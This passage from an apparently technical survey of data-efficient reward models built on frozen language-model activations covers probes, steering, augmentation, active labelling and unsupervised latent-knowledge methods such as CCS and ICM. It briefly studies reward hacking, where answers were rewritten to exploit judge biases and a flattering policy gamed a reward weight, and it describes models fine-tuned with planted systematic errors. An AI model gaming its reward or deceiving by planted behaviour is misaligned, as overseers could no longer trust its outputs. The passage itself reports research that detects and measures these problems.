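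The probe used 40,067 preference pairs, a fifth of what the other methods had. Using more pairs didn't improve it, and probes with two or three layers did worse because they overfitted. The smallest sample Li and colleagues tried was about 10,000 pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how well a probe would do with a few hundred.

### A reward for every token

A probe on the last token can miss information that the model represented earlier in its answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, introduce SWIFT, first called ELHSR, which reads every token. For token t, SWIFT joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. One linear function of this vector gives a reward r_t, and another, squeezed between 0 and 1, gives a gate g_t. The score of the whole answer is the weighted average

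R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t.

The gates let a few important tokens determine the score. In the examples that Guo and colleagues inspected, words such as "answer", mathematical symbols and the end-of-response marker often had the most influence. SWIFT has 180,000 to 300,000 trainable parameters, and scoring an answer takes very little extra computation because the model already computed the activations while writing the answer.

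The target is again correctness. For each dataset, SWIFT learned from 6,000 questions with eight answers each, or 48,000 automatic labels. The table compares SWIFT with a Skywork reward model used as released and with EurusRM-7B, a reward model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the same datasets and solutions. Each figure is the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, averaged over three answering models and over 4, 16 and 64 candidates.

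| Dataset | Skywork | Fine-tuned EurusRM | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9 | 51.1 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.4 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 72.8 |
| Code comprehension | 62.4 | 63.7 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.2 | 77.8 | 80.8 |

The fine-tuned model is the fairer comparison, since Skywork was not trained on these answering models' solutions. SWIFT clearly beats the fine-tuned model on MATH and code comprehension and roughly matches it on GSM8K. But SWIFT's accuracy was still rising at 6,000 questions, so "data-efficient" here means it needs less data than a large reward model, not that a few hundred labels are enough.

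SWIFT uses the answering model's internal state, which a separate reward model can't access. This state may include an estimate of success like the value axis that Jiang and colleagues found. A version of SWIFT given only the logits, the numbers from which a model computes its next-token probabilities, still averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as Skywork. Some of the signal is therefore present in the model's confidence in the tokens it writes. This confidence is a better guide to an answer's correctness than to its tone. Because SWIFT relies on one model's activations, users have to train a new version for each answering model.

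### Sparse features as inputs

Another approach is to select promising directions in the activations first, which leaves fewer weights to learn from the labels. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild a model's activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features. Because only a few are active on any one text, many correspond to something a person can recognise.

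Liu and colleagues used existing autoencoders, which are trained without preference labels, for Gemma and Llama models. They counted how often each feature was active on preferred and on rejected responses, then kept the 128 features most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. Their method, SparseRM, measures how far a response's activation extends along the direction of each of these 256 features, and a small network turns the measurements into a score.

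The SparseRM experiments covered three targets: truthfulness, which is a form of correctness, and two kinds of safety preference. Each reward model trained on about 1,000 pairs. The safety experiments used another 1,000 for validation, which would also count toward a small label budget. With Gemma-2-9B, SparseRM was more accurate than four LoRA-trained reward models on truthfulness and than most of them on safety. It had 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with at least 39 million for the LoRA models.

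The sparse features themselves contributed little to this accuracy, as tests with other inputs show.

| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| 256 selected feature directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

If 256 random directions work nearly as well as the selected ones, the relevant information must be spread widely through the activation, and these pairs must be easy to tell apart. However, Mukherjee and Sitaram's larger probe reached only 64.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used for the first column. Liu and colleagues may have built their pairs to contrast safe and unsafe responses more sharply.

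The SparseRM paper argues that the selected features matter more when the data change. To test this, a policy wrote new pairs of responses and was trained only on the pairs that the reward model ranked the right way round. Policies trained on pairs filtered by SparseRM scored 79.9%, 60.4% and 65.2% on the three tests, compared with 78.7%, 59.5% and 64.9% when the reward head read the whole activation. SparseRM's advantage was at most 1.2 points, which could easily be chance, given about 1,000 test examples for each kind of safety and results reported only for the best of five rounds.

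### Steering a judge with a dozen examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Chai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses the fewest labels of all. The method edits the activations of a model acting as a judge and then reads the model's ordinary output, so it doesn't train a readout in the usual sense.

The edit changes the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units within each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, without changing any weights. The method first runs the judge on the labelled examples, each with its correct verdict, and records every head's average output at the last token. A search then selects the heads whose averages most improve the judge's verdicts. To score a new response, the method overwrites those heads' outputs with the recorded averages, asks the judge whether the response meets the criterion, and takes the probability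 of "Yes" as the score.

An earlier version of the paper, *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), gives results on RewardBench, which mixes correctness with human preference. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and up to 130 examples for each category of question, the steered judge was right on 77.2% of pairs. The same model got 72.0% when asked which response was better, 74.6% with eight examples in its prompt, and 73.6% after LoRA fine-tuning on 130 examples. With only 12 examples, the steered judge reached 76.1%.

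Twelve examples can teach a model little about what good answers look like, so they must mainly activate something it already had. Part of the effect may come from the model adjusting to the question. Without steering, the judge's "Yes" probabilities picked the better response 50.1% of the time, no better than chance, although its direct comparisons were far more accurate. Steering evidently fixed the scoring method, so the gain of about five points over direct comparison better measures what the labels added.

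The same version also tests reward hacking, using a benchmark called PreferenceHack. Each pair contains a correct answer and an incorrect one. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the incorrect answer to appeal to a known bias, by making it longer, formatting it as a list or giving it a positive tone. A judge passes if it prefers the correct answer. For each bias there were 80 labelled examples and 920 test pairs, with these results for text:

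| Judge | Length | Format | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked directly | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| Same, with eight examples in the prompt | 8.7% | 47.4% | 87.3% |
| Same, classifier on selected attention heads | 73.5% | 65.8% | 93.8% |
| Same, steered with examples | 78.4% | 68.3% | 96.7% |

The large rise on length, from 1.4% to 78.4%, shows that 80 labels can reverse a known bias. It doesn't show whether the judge now gives more weight to correctness, because the 80 examples contain the same bias as the test pairs. In the length test, the incorrect answer is always the one that GPT-4o-mini lengthened, so a judge could pass nearly every time by preferring the shorter answer. Pairs in which the longer answer is correct would help to settle the question.

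The other model tested, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 14.5% to only 49.2% on length, so steering doesn't always remove the bias. None of these tests trains a policy against the score. In the later version, Chai and colleagues report that the method also withstands noisy examples and misleading reward signals.

### Where the small readouts stop helping

These methods work when the frozen model already separates good answers from bad ones. The steered judge is the clearest example of this limit. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, Qwen was right 58.6% of the time when asked directly and 57.1% after steering with 130 examples. On reasoning questions, steering raised its accuracy from 70.6% to 78.9%. Li and colleagues chose models already trained on code because they expected probes to work better on them. GPT-3.5's activations were not available, so they scored its programs with another model's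 activations, and the gain shrank to about four points.

Nearly all the tests also draw on the same source as the labels. Q-Probe is a small exception. Li and colleagues trained the probe on 464 problems and also tested it on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. The model solved 34% of these with the probe, compared with 30% when it gave its most probable answers and 33% when its prompt included five worked examples. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so these differences are weak evidence of an advantage. On new problems from the original set, the probe led the same two baselines by eight and four points.

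### Extra pairs without extra judgments

If the activations are good but labels are scarce, researchers can use the existing labels to create more training pairs. Galatolo and Beloucif did this by having a probe label new text. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) create new activations directly instead of generating text.

The method, LENS, uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of small networks. The first compresses a response's activation into a cloud of possible points in a 16-dimensional space, and the second turns a point from that space back into an activation. Training also pushes apart the clouds for preferred and rejected responses. LENS makes a new pair by adding random noise to the points for an existing pair and converting them back into activations. The new pair keeps the old label, and a small reward head learns from both the original and new pairs.

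This assumes that a small step in the 16-dimensional space rarely changes which response is better. Tao and colleagues prove a version of this for r*, the best reward that the head could learn. If e⁺ and e⁻ are the original activations and ê⁺ and ê⁻ the new ones, then with high probability

r*(ê⁺) − r*(ê⁻) ≥ r*(e⁺) − r*(e⁻) − O(σ√m) − O(ε),

where σ is the size of the noise, m is the number of dimensions, and ε is the VAE's error in reconstructing activations. With σ at 0.1 and m at 16, as in their experiments, σ√m is 0.4. If the constants were 1 and ε were negligible, a pair whose original gap was 1 would keep a gap of at least 0.6. For a pair with a gap of 0.3, the bound would allow the label to become wrong. So the guarantee is strongest for easy pairs, from which the head has least to learn.

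A second theorem gives conditions under which the extra pairs reduce the reward head's error on new data. One condition is that the VAE's reconstruction error shrinks as the number of original pairs N grows. Comparing the terms suggests that this error must shrink faster than 1/√N, which is hard for a network trained on the same small dataset.

The experiments are more encouraging. Tao and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 1,000 from a dataset of preferences between summaries, so the labels express human preference. Each reward model then chose the best of 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a large Skywork reward model scored the choices in place of people. The baselines added newly written responses to the dataset and used another trained reward model to rank them.

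| Method | HH-RLHF: 1,000 pairs → eightfold | Summaries: 1,000 pairs → eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, new text | 1.49 → 1.93 | 0.69 → 1.23 |
| LoRA, new text | 1.28 → 1.61 | 0.57 → 1.15 |
| Head on frozen activations, new text | 1.43 → 1.73 | 0.78 → 1.11 |
| Head, noise added directly to activations | 1.43 → 1.46 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| Head, LENS | 1.43 → 2.20 | 0.78 → 1.48 |

Before any expansion, the head on frozen activations did about as well as full fine-tuning with the same 1,000 labels, and better than LoRA. LENS then improved the head more than new text did. This is surprising because the new text came with fresh judgments from a trained reward model, whereas LENS only varied existing activations. The head may have been overfitting the 1,000 pairs, and the noise may have made it rely less on small details, much as a penalty on large weights would. With only 100 original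 pairs, fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

All of these scores come from another reward model, which may share biases with the methods it evaluates. In a further test, GPT-4 compared two models, each fine-tuned on responses that one of the competing reward models had selected, and 61% of the time it preferred the one that used LENS. Neither test involved people, and both used prompts from the same kind of data as the labels.

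### Two candidate pairs for the next label

LENS works with a fixed set of labelled pairs, but someone who is still collecting labels can choose which pairs to show people. Suppose annotators have labelled the 400 pairs from the earlier example, whose responses differ a lot in specificity but hardly at all in praise, and the budget allows one more label. In the first candidate pair, the responses differ by one unit of specificity and contain equal praise. In the second, they differ by one unit of praise and are equally specific.

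Fisher information measures how precisely a set of labels determines the weights. In the Bradley-Terry model, a pair whose features differ by the vector x adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the information, where p is the probability that people choose the first response. When p is close to a half, a one-unit difference in a single feature adds about 0.25. If the features vary independently, the standard error of each weight is one divided by the square root of its information.

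| | Specificity pair | Praise pair |
|---|---|---|
| Information about that weight, before → after | 100 → 100.25 | 1 → 1.25 |
| Standard error, before → after | 0.1000 → 0.0999 | 1.00 → 0.89 |

The label on the praise pair reduces the error in the weight on praise by about 11%, while the label on the specificity pair reduces the error in the weight on specificity by about 0.1%. Getting the same proportional improvement for specificity would take 100 more labels like the one on the specificity pair. The praise label also improves the estimate of the weight that the flattering policy exploited.

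With thousands of features, we need a single number to rank the pairs. A standard choice is the determinant of the information matrix, which in this example is the product of the two entries. It starts at 100 and rises to 100.25 with the specificity pair, or to 125 with the praise pair. In *Reviving The Classics* (2025), Shen and colleagues select pairs this way for reward models on frozen embeddings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) calls the method more principled than earlier rules of thumb.

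With a frozen model, x stays the same as labels accumulate, which makes the determinant easy to update. But a direction can be poorly covered simply because it is irrelevant. A 4,096-dimensional activation may have thousands of directions that don't affect people's preferences, and the determinant rewards measuring all of them.

### Heads that disagree

Another way to find informative pairs is to train several reward heads and see where their predictions differ. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) puts ten small nonlinear heads on the frozen last-layer activations of Gemini Nano. Each head starts from different random weights, and a penalty limits how far training on the labels moves it from them. The heads therefore give similar predictions for responses like the labelled ones and more varied predictions for others.

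An average prediction of 50% can mean that the heads disagree or that they all predict a close choice. If every head gives a 50% chance that people prefer response A, the label is unpredictable but provides no information about which heads are right. If half of the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the label provides about 0.53 bits of that information. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which concerns sequences of actions rather than text, uses a criterion of this kind, the mutual information between the label and the reward model's parameters.

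For each prompt, Dwaracherla and colleagues had Gemini Nano write 100 responses and compared four ways of choosing two of them to label:

- Passive selection takes two at random.
- Boltzmann selection favours responses with high predicted reward and uses only a single head.
- Infomax takes the pair on which the ten heads' predictions vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one head at random and takes its favourite response, then repeats this until another head's favourite is different.

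The aim was to learn human preferences, but the choices came from a reward model instead of people. This simulated rater was based on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to Anthropic's preference data. Each reward model being tested then picked the best of 100 responses to each new prompt, and the same simulated rater judged the results.

Double Thompson sampling did best, matching what passive selection achieved with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell behind, probably because it used labels to learn the exact scores of responses that were clearly poor. Double Thompson sampling selects only responses that some head ranks first, so it largely avoids the irrelevant directions that cause problems for the determinant rule. Infomax is also a reasonable choice for someone with 300 labels, which is still in the early stage.

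The ten heads predicted individual choices no better than a single head, but they were better at predicting pairs of choices jointly, which requires representing how an answer to one question should change the prediction for another. Ordinary test accuracy therefore would not measure whether a set of heads is useful for choosing which questions to label.

Two years later, a largely overlapping team extended the approach in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with 100 extra heads, and updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. Training the main reward head now also changed the layers beneath it, so the head was no longer a readout of a frozen model. From 16 responses to each prompt, the algorithm chose the two on which the heads' predictions varied most.

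In one of their examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing pairs at random would sometimes mean paying a person to compare the first pair.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they got this figure by extending fitted curves well beyond the data. Better selection of pairs explains only part of the tenfold gain. The new method also kept collecting labels on the current policy's responses, while the baseline collected all its labels on the starting model's. This change helped considerably even when the algorithm chose pairs at random.

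In both studies, one simulated rater provides the labels and judges the outcome. It follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and judges unusual pairs as reliably as familiar ones. People may find the pairs that an algorithm selects harder to compare, and their extra mistakes would reduce the number of labels saved. For small projects, a trial with human annotators and a few hundred labels would be much more informative than a larger simulation.

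### Features shared between people

All of these methods learn one reward for everyone, even when people disagree. Suppose half of a group likes detailed answers and the other half dislikes them just as much. A shared reward gives detail a weight of about zero, no matter how many labels the group provides, so it fits nobody. Fitting a separate reward model to each person would solve this, but few people will label thousands of pairs.

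Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, propose a compromise. Everyone shares a set of reward features φ, which the model learns from many people's choices, and each person h has their own weights on them:

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y),

for a prompt x and response y. The target is the preference of one individual. When a new person arrives, the features stay fixed and only w_h has to be learned, so the expensive part of the learning uses other people's labels.

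With 30 labels, and ignoring constants, the error bound for fixed features falls from about 12 score points (√(4,096/30)) for a probe on a full activation to about 0.4 (√(5/30)) for a probe on five shared features. For the group that disagrees about detail, suppose each person's true weight is +1 or −1 and the responses in a pair typically differ by one unit. Sixteen labels then give a standard error of roughly 0.5, enough to tell the two kinds of people apart about 98% of the time.

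Active selection would help here as well. With five features, a handful of well-chosen pairs can cover every direction, and few labels go to irrelevant directions. One could also use ArmoRM's 19 heads as the features and learn only how much each person values honesty, brevity and so on. However, if nobody in the original group cared whether a reply used their regional dialect, the shared features may leave dialect out, and a new person who cares about it will get a poor fit.

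This could happen even if the underlying model represents dialect well, because the shared features leave out whatever did not help predict the original group's choices. Keeping more features would reduce the risk but require more labels from each newcomer. To measure the problem, researchers would have to exclude entire groups of people from the data used to learn the features, since new choices by people already in that data would not reveal it.

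## Experiments that look for latent knowledge with few or no labels

The readouts compared so far all learned their target from labels. Other studies look for a direction in the activations that behaves the way truth should, and use labels only afterwards or not at all. Most test questions with a correct answer, so that researchers can check the results. Only two test preferences between responses.

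### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the fact that exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true.

CCS starts from many contrast pairs like the one for the wine stain, in which a text x⁺ ends with "yes" and a text x⁻ ends with "no". It takes the last token's activation for each text, then subtracts the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation and the average "no" activation from each "no" activation. Without this centring, the most obvious difference within every pair would be the word at the end.

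A linear probe turns each centred activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over all the questions:

(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would also be zero if the probe output 0.5 for everything. The confidence term prevents this because it is small only when at least one probability is close to zero. For a single pair, the loss works out as follows.

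| Probe's verdict | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Both false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| "Yes" is right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "No" is right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two confident verdicts contradict each other but have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both ends and reported the higher accuracy, which requires the test set's labels. They also sketch a way to choose the end without labels, using statements joined by "and".

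*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested CCS on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, reading comprehension and common sense, with at most 600 unlabelled questions from each. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that split the answers evenly between the two options. A probe fitted to labels for the same questions reached 83.7%, 12.5 points higher than CCS. More unlabelled text would probably not close this gap, because CCS often did well with very few contrast pairs, and sometimes with only one.

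CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. With the model UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence of latent knowledge than it seems, because Burns and colleagues found that starting the prompt with correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The drop in direct-answer accuracy may therefore come from the unusual prompt and not from the model imitating mistakes.

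### Other features with the same consistency

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question has the property, such as having an even number of words, and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has zero loss, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, even though the probe's answers depend only on that property.

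A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, as those of real probes do. Take any trained probe, and wherever its answer differs from h, replace both probabilities with one minus their value. The probe now answers h on every question. The loss stays the same, provided that it treats high and low probabilities alike. (The original loss doesn't quite do this, since "both true" costs more than "both false" in the table. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version.)

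These theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may not be able to express them. For example, the number of words in the question is the same in both halves of a contrast pair, so a linear probe that used only this number would give both halves the same probability and have a high loss. To get a low loss, a linear probe needs a direction that reverses when the answer reverses, such as one that represents whether the answer agrees with an opinion given earlier in the prompt. Experiments are needed to find out which of these directions a model has and which one training finds.

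In their most artificial experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two other label-free methods, a clustering algorithm and principal component analysis, then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. The two other methods separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly.

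A more realistic version added a sentence in which a character called Alice calls the review positive or negative, again at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. The probes might be detecting a representation of Alice's belief or, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, just whether the last word matches the word in Alice's sentence. In another version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about companies and the rest gave the right one, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

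Probes fitted to labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the correct answer. But nothing in the label-free methods favored it over a more prominent feature. Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model will behave like truth, so people could examine each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing what many different groups believe helps a model predict internet text.

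In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues propose sorting the contrast pairs into clusters and centring each cluster separately. If the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts fell into different clusters, centring would remove the average difference between them before the search began. The method seems less suited to a distractor that doesn't divide the prompts into clear clusters.

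Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and several other methods on more natural distractors in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. One dataset consists of political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, and the prompt specified which to classify. Most methods found political leaning even when the prompt specified factual accuracy, because political leaning was the more salient feature in Llama 3.1 8B.

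They also studied training sets in which nearly all the examples are correct, and questions with no definite answer, such as whether a political value is right. No method handled either reliably. Preference data largely avoid imbalance, because shuffling the order of the two responses makes "A is better" true about half the time. But many preference questions have no definite answer, so a method that is confident about all of them would be misleading.

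### The first principal component as a preference probe

The CCS loss may contribute little to the method's success. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, does not use the consistency between a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues applied PCA to the differences between the vectors for each statement and its negation and got 70.1% accuracy, only a point less than with CCS. Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA and CCS agreed on more questions than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

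Maiya and colleagues applied PCA to preferences in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. They show a model two responses and ask which is better, then end the prompt with either "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". If h⁺ and h⁻ are the last token's activations in the two cases, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are their averages over all pairs, the centred difference is

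d = (h⁺ − μ⁺) − (h⁻ − μ⁻).

As in CCS, centring removes the effect of the different endings. Ideally, most of what remains reflects whether the model represents the stated choice as the right one. The label-free probe is the first principal component of these differences. The supervised probe is a logistic regression trained on the same differences with labels.

For example, suppose the differences vary by ±2 along a direction for quality and by ±1 along a direction for tone. The variances are 4 and 1, so PCA picks quality. If tone varied by ±3, PCA would pick tone, and collecting more unlabelled pairs would not change that.

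Maiya and colleagues used chat models from four families, with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, both kinds of probe matched people's choices between chatbot responses with an F1 score of about 0.8 (F1 balances false alarms against misses), outperforming prompting. Six other datasets covered common sense and the quality of summaries and stories, which people had rated for qualities such as coherence. On these, the label-free probe beat the models' stated choices (averaged over both orders of the responses) for every model except the smallest. A probe on a small model usually beat the stated choices of much larger models from the same family.

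Supervised probes fitted to 5,000 labelled examples improved on this. The gain was largest for text quality, probably because ratings of coherence or empathy depend more on the particular raters. With the same 5,000 examples, supervised probes also beat LoRA and full fine-tuning of three Gemma 2 models. But on text quality the fine-tuned models did worse than the probe that used no labels, which suggests that the fine-tuning worked poorly. Maiya and colleagues trained the models to state their choice, in a single pass over the data. Mukherjee and Sitaram's full fine-tuning, which also trained a judge to write its verdict, gave similarly disappointing results. Fine-tuning with a reward head might have done better. The experiments also don't show how supervised probes trained on 300 labels compare with label-free ones.

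All of these models had already gone through post-training, usually including preference training, so the label-free probe still depends on the developers' earlier labels. Preference training may even be why the difference between better and worse responses is the largest source of variation. Running PCA on the pretrained versions of the same models would help show how much the probe depends on those labels.

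The probes' directions also differ in how well they generalize to other datasets. Maiya and colleagues fitted probes for Llama 3.1 70B on each of the six datasets and tested them on the other five. The table gives the range of F1 scores on each test dataset.

| Tested on | Label-free probes | Supervised probes |
|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM (summaries) | 0.77 | 0.63–0.78 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.76 | 0.58–0.77 |
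| HANNA (stories) | 0.70–0.71 | 0.59–0.71 |
| ROCStories (story endings) | 0.98–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| MCTACO (events and time) | 0.95 | 0.67–0.96 |
| CaTeRS (order of events) | 0.78 | 0.62–0.77 |

Label-free probes trained on different datasets found mostly similar directions, apart from their sign, while the directions found by supervised probes were close to perpendicular to each other. PCA seems to find one general direction for whether the stated choice is right, so it works well for people who agree with the model's general judgment. Someone with unusual tastes would get the same direction as everyone else, and would need labels to change it.

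In another test, they fitted probes to the ordinary part of LLMBar and applied them to its adversarial part. All methods became less accurate, but the probes' accuracy fell less than that of prompting on all but one group of pairs. A probe is unlikely to learn from the ordinary pairs that shorter responses are better, so this result is harder to attribute to length than that of Mukherjee and Sitaram, who fitted theirs on the adversarial pairs.

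Removing a probe's direction from the activations at every layer changed the models' F1 scores on MT-Bench by at most 0.03, so the models evidently don't need that direction to state their choice. This may be because judging a choice already written in the prompt uses different features from making the choice. The direction may also be one of several that carry the same information.

Comparing layers shows that information can be present without being salient. The supervised probes improved gradually until about halfway through the network. The label-free probes stayed near an F1 score of 0.5, then jumped to about 0.8 within a few layers. In the layers before the jump, the supervised probes could find a direction that PCA missed because other features varied more.

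### Models with planted errors

To test whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's output, researchers need a model whose output is wrong in ways they have chosen. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created 96 such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice but makes a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, it accepts a sum for Bob only if the first digit is one too high.

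Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. In Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's output coincide, so a probe that fits the labels could be tracking either one. This ambiguity is much like the one in the human-simulator objection, but here the researchers can check which kind of probe they got.

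They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers had an AUROC of 0.53 on Bob's hard questions, and a probe fitted to correct answers in Alice's prompts had an AUROC of 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The table shows the percentage of this gap that each probe recovered on Bob's hard questions, so an AUROC of 0.70 would count as 50%.

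| Probe on contrast pairs | Fitted on Alice's easy questions | Fitted on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, with labels | 75% | not tested |
| Difference between averages, with labels | 72% | not tested |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| First principal component | 54% | 36% |

Logistic regression recovered 89% of the gap when the questions with Bob were no harder than those used for fitting. A probe can therefore usually find the correct answer even when the model gives a different one. This is encouraging for linear probes in general, but these probes used up to 4,000 labels.

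The label-free methods also relied on human knowledge. Labels determined the sign of each direction, and someone had to know that the model could be trusted on Alice's easy questions. Without that knowledge, one would fit CCS to all the questions, which reduced its recovery from 54% to 15% even though Mallen and colleagues still supplied the right sign. With both names in the data, the contrast between Alice's and Bob's answers probably becomes one of the most prominent features.

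Label-free probes were also more sensitive to wording than logistic regression. When the prompts for Mistral 7B used many different templates instead of one, CCS fell from 67% to about zero and PCA from 59% to 6%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending each of the varied prompts with the same question restored much of the label-free probes' performance.

Supervised probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's output and therefore repeated Bob's errors. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer that achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance on the type of data that has labels. Someone fitting a preference probe can follow this rule without any extra labels.

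The quirky models may be an easy case. They learned the correct answers during pretraining and the errors only later, during brief fine-tuning. Most of the experiments also used LoRA, which changes the model only slightly. The best probe's recovery was 76% with LoRA and 69% with full fine-tuning of the same models. A misconception learned during pretraining might be harder to separate from the truth.

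### A few good labels or many poor ones

Someone with a fixed budget can buy good labels or a larger number of weak ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) study this choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using fine-tuning and prompting but no probes. Their weak labels come from a small language model and cost a tenth as much as good ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA, first on weak labels and then on good ones. The table gives the accuracy of the best mixture of weak and good labels at each budget, averaged over three tasks with correct answers.

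| Budget, in good labels | Weak labels in the best mixture | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| 65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

With a very small budget, it is best to buy only weak labels, because there aren't enough good ones to train on. With a large budget, it is best to buy only good ones. In between, with enough money for about 300 good labels, it is best to spend roughly half on each kind.

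Adding two examples to every prompt improved accuracy by up to five points, and it made little difference whether their labels were good or weak. Mallen and Belrose think the examples help by making the task more salient in the model's activations. Larger models also needed fewer labels. On a binary version of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, 256 good labels were enough to bring out most of what Llama 3 70B could do, but they were not always enough for the 8-billion-parameter version.

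For preferences, the obvious weak labels are an AI system's judgments. The results carry over only if those judgments are a noisy version of what the person wants. If the system consistently rates long answers higher and the person prefers short ones, collecting more of its judgments trains the model towards the wrong target.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) avoid external labels altogether in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works through a model's outputs and doesn't read its activations. It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. For examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the search tries to maximise

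α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where P is the model's own probability for a label and α sets the balance between the two parts. If four labels follow a single concept and the model predicts each with probability 0.9, the sum is −0.42. If they follow no pattern and the model can only guess, the sum is −2.77.

The search starts by giving eight examples random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It may also keep a change that lowers the score, but this becomes less likely as the search goes on. In preference data, "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". Without the rule against such contradictions, the search nearly always gave every example the same label, which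 makes each label easy to predict.

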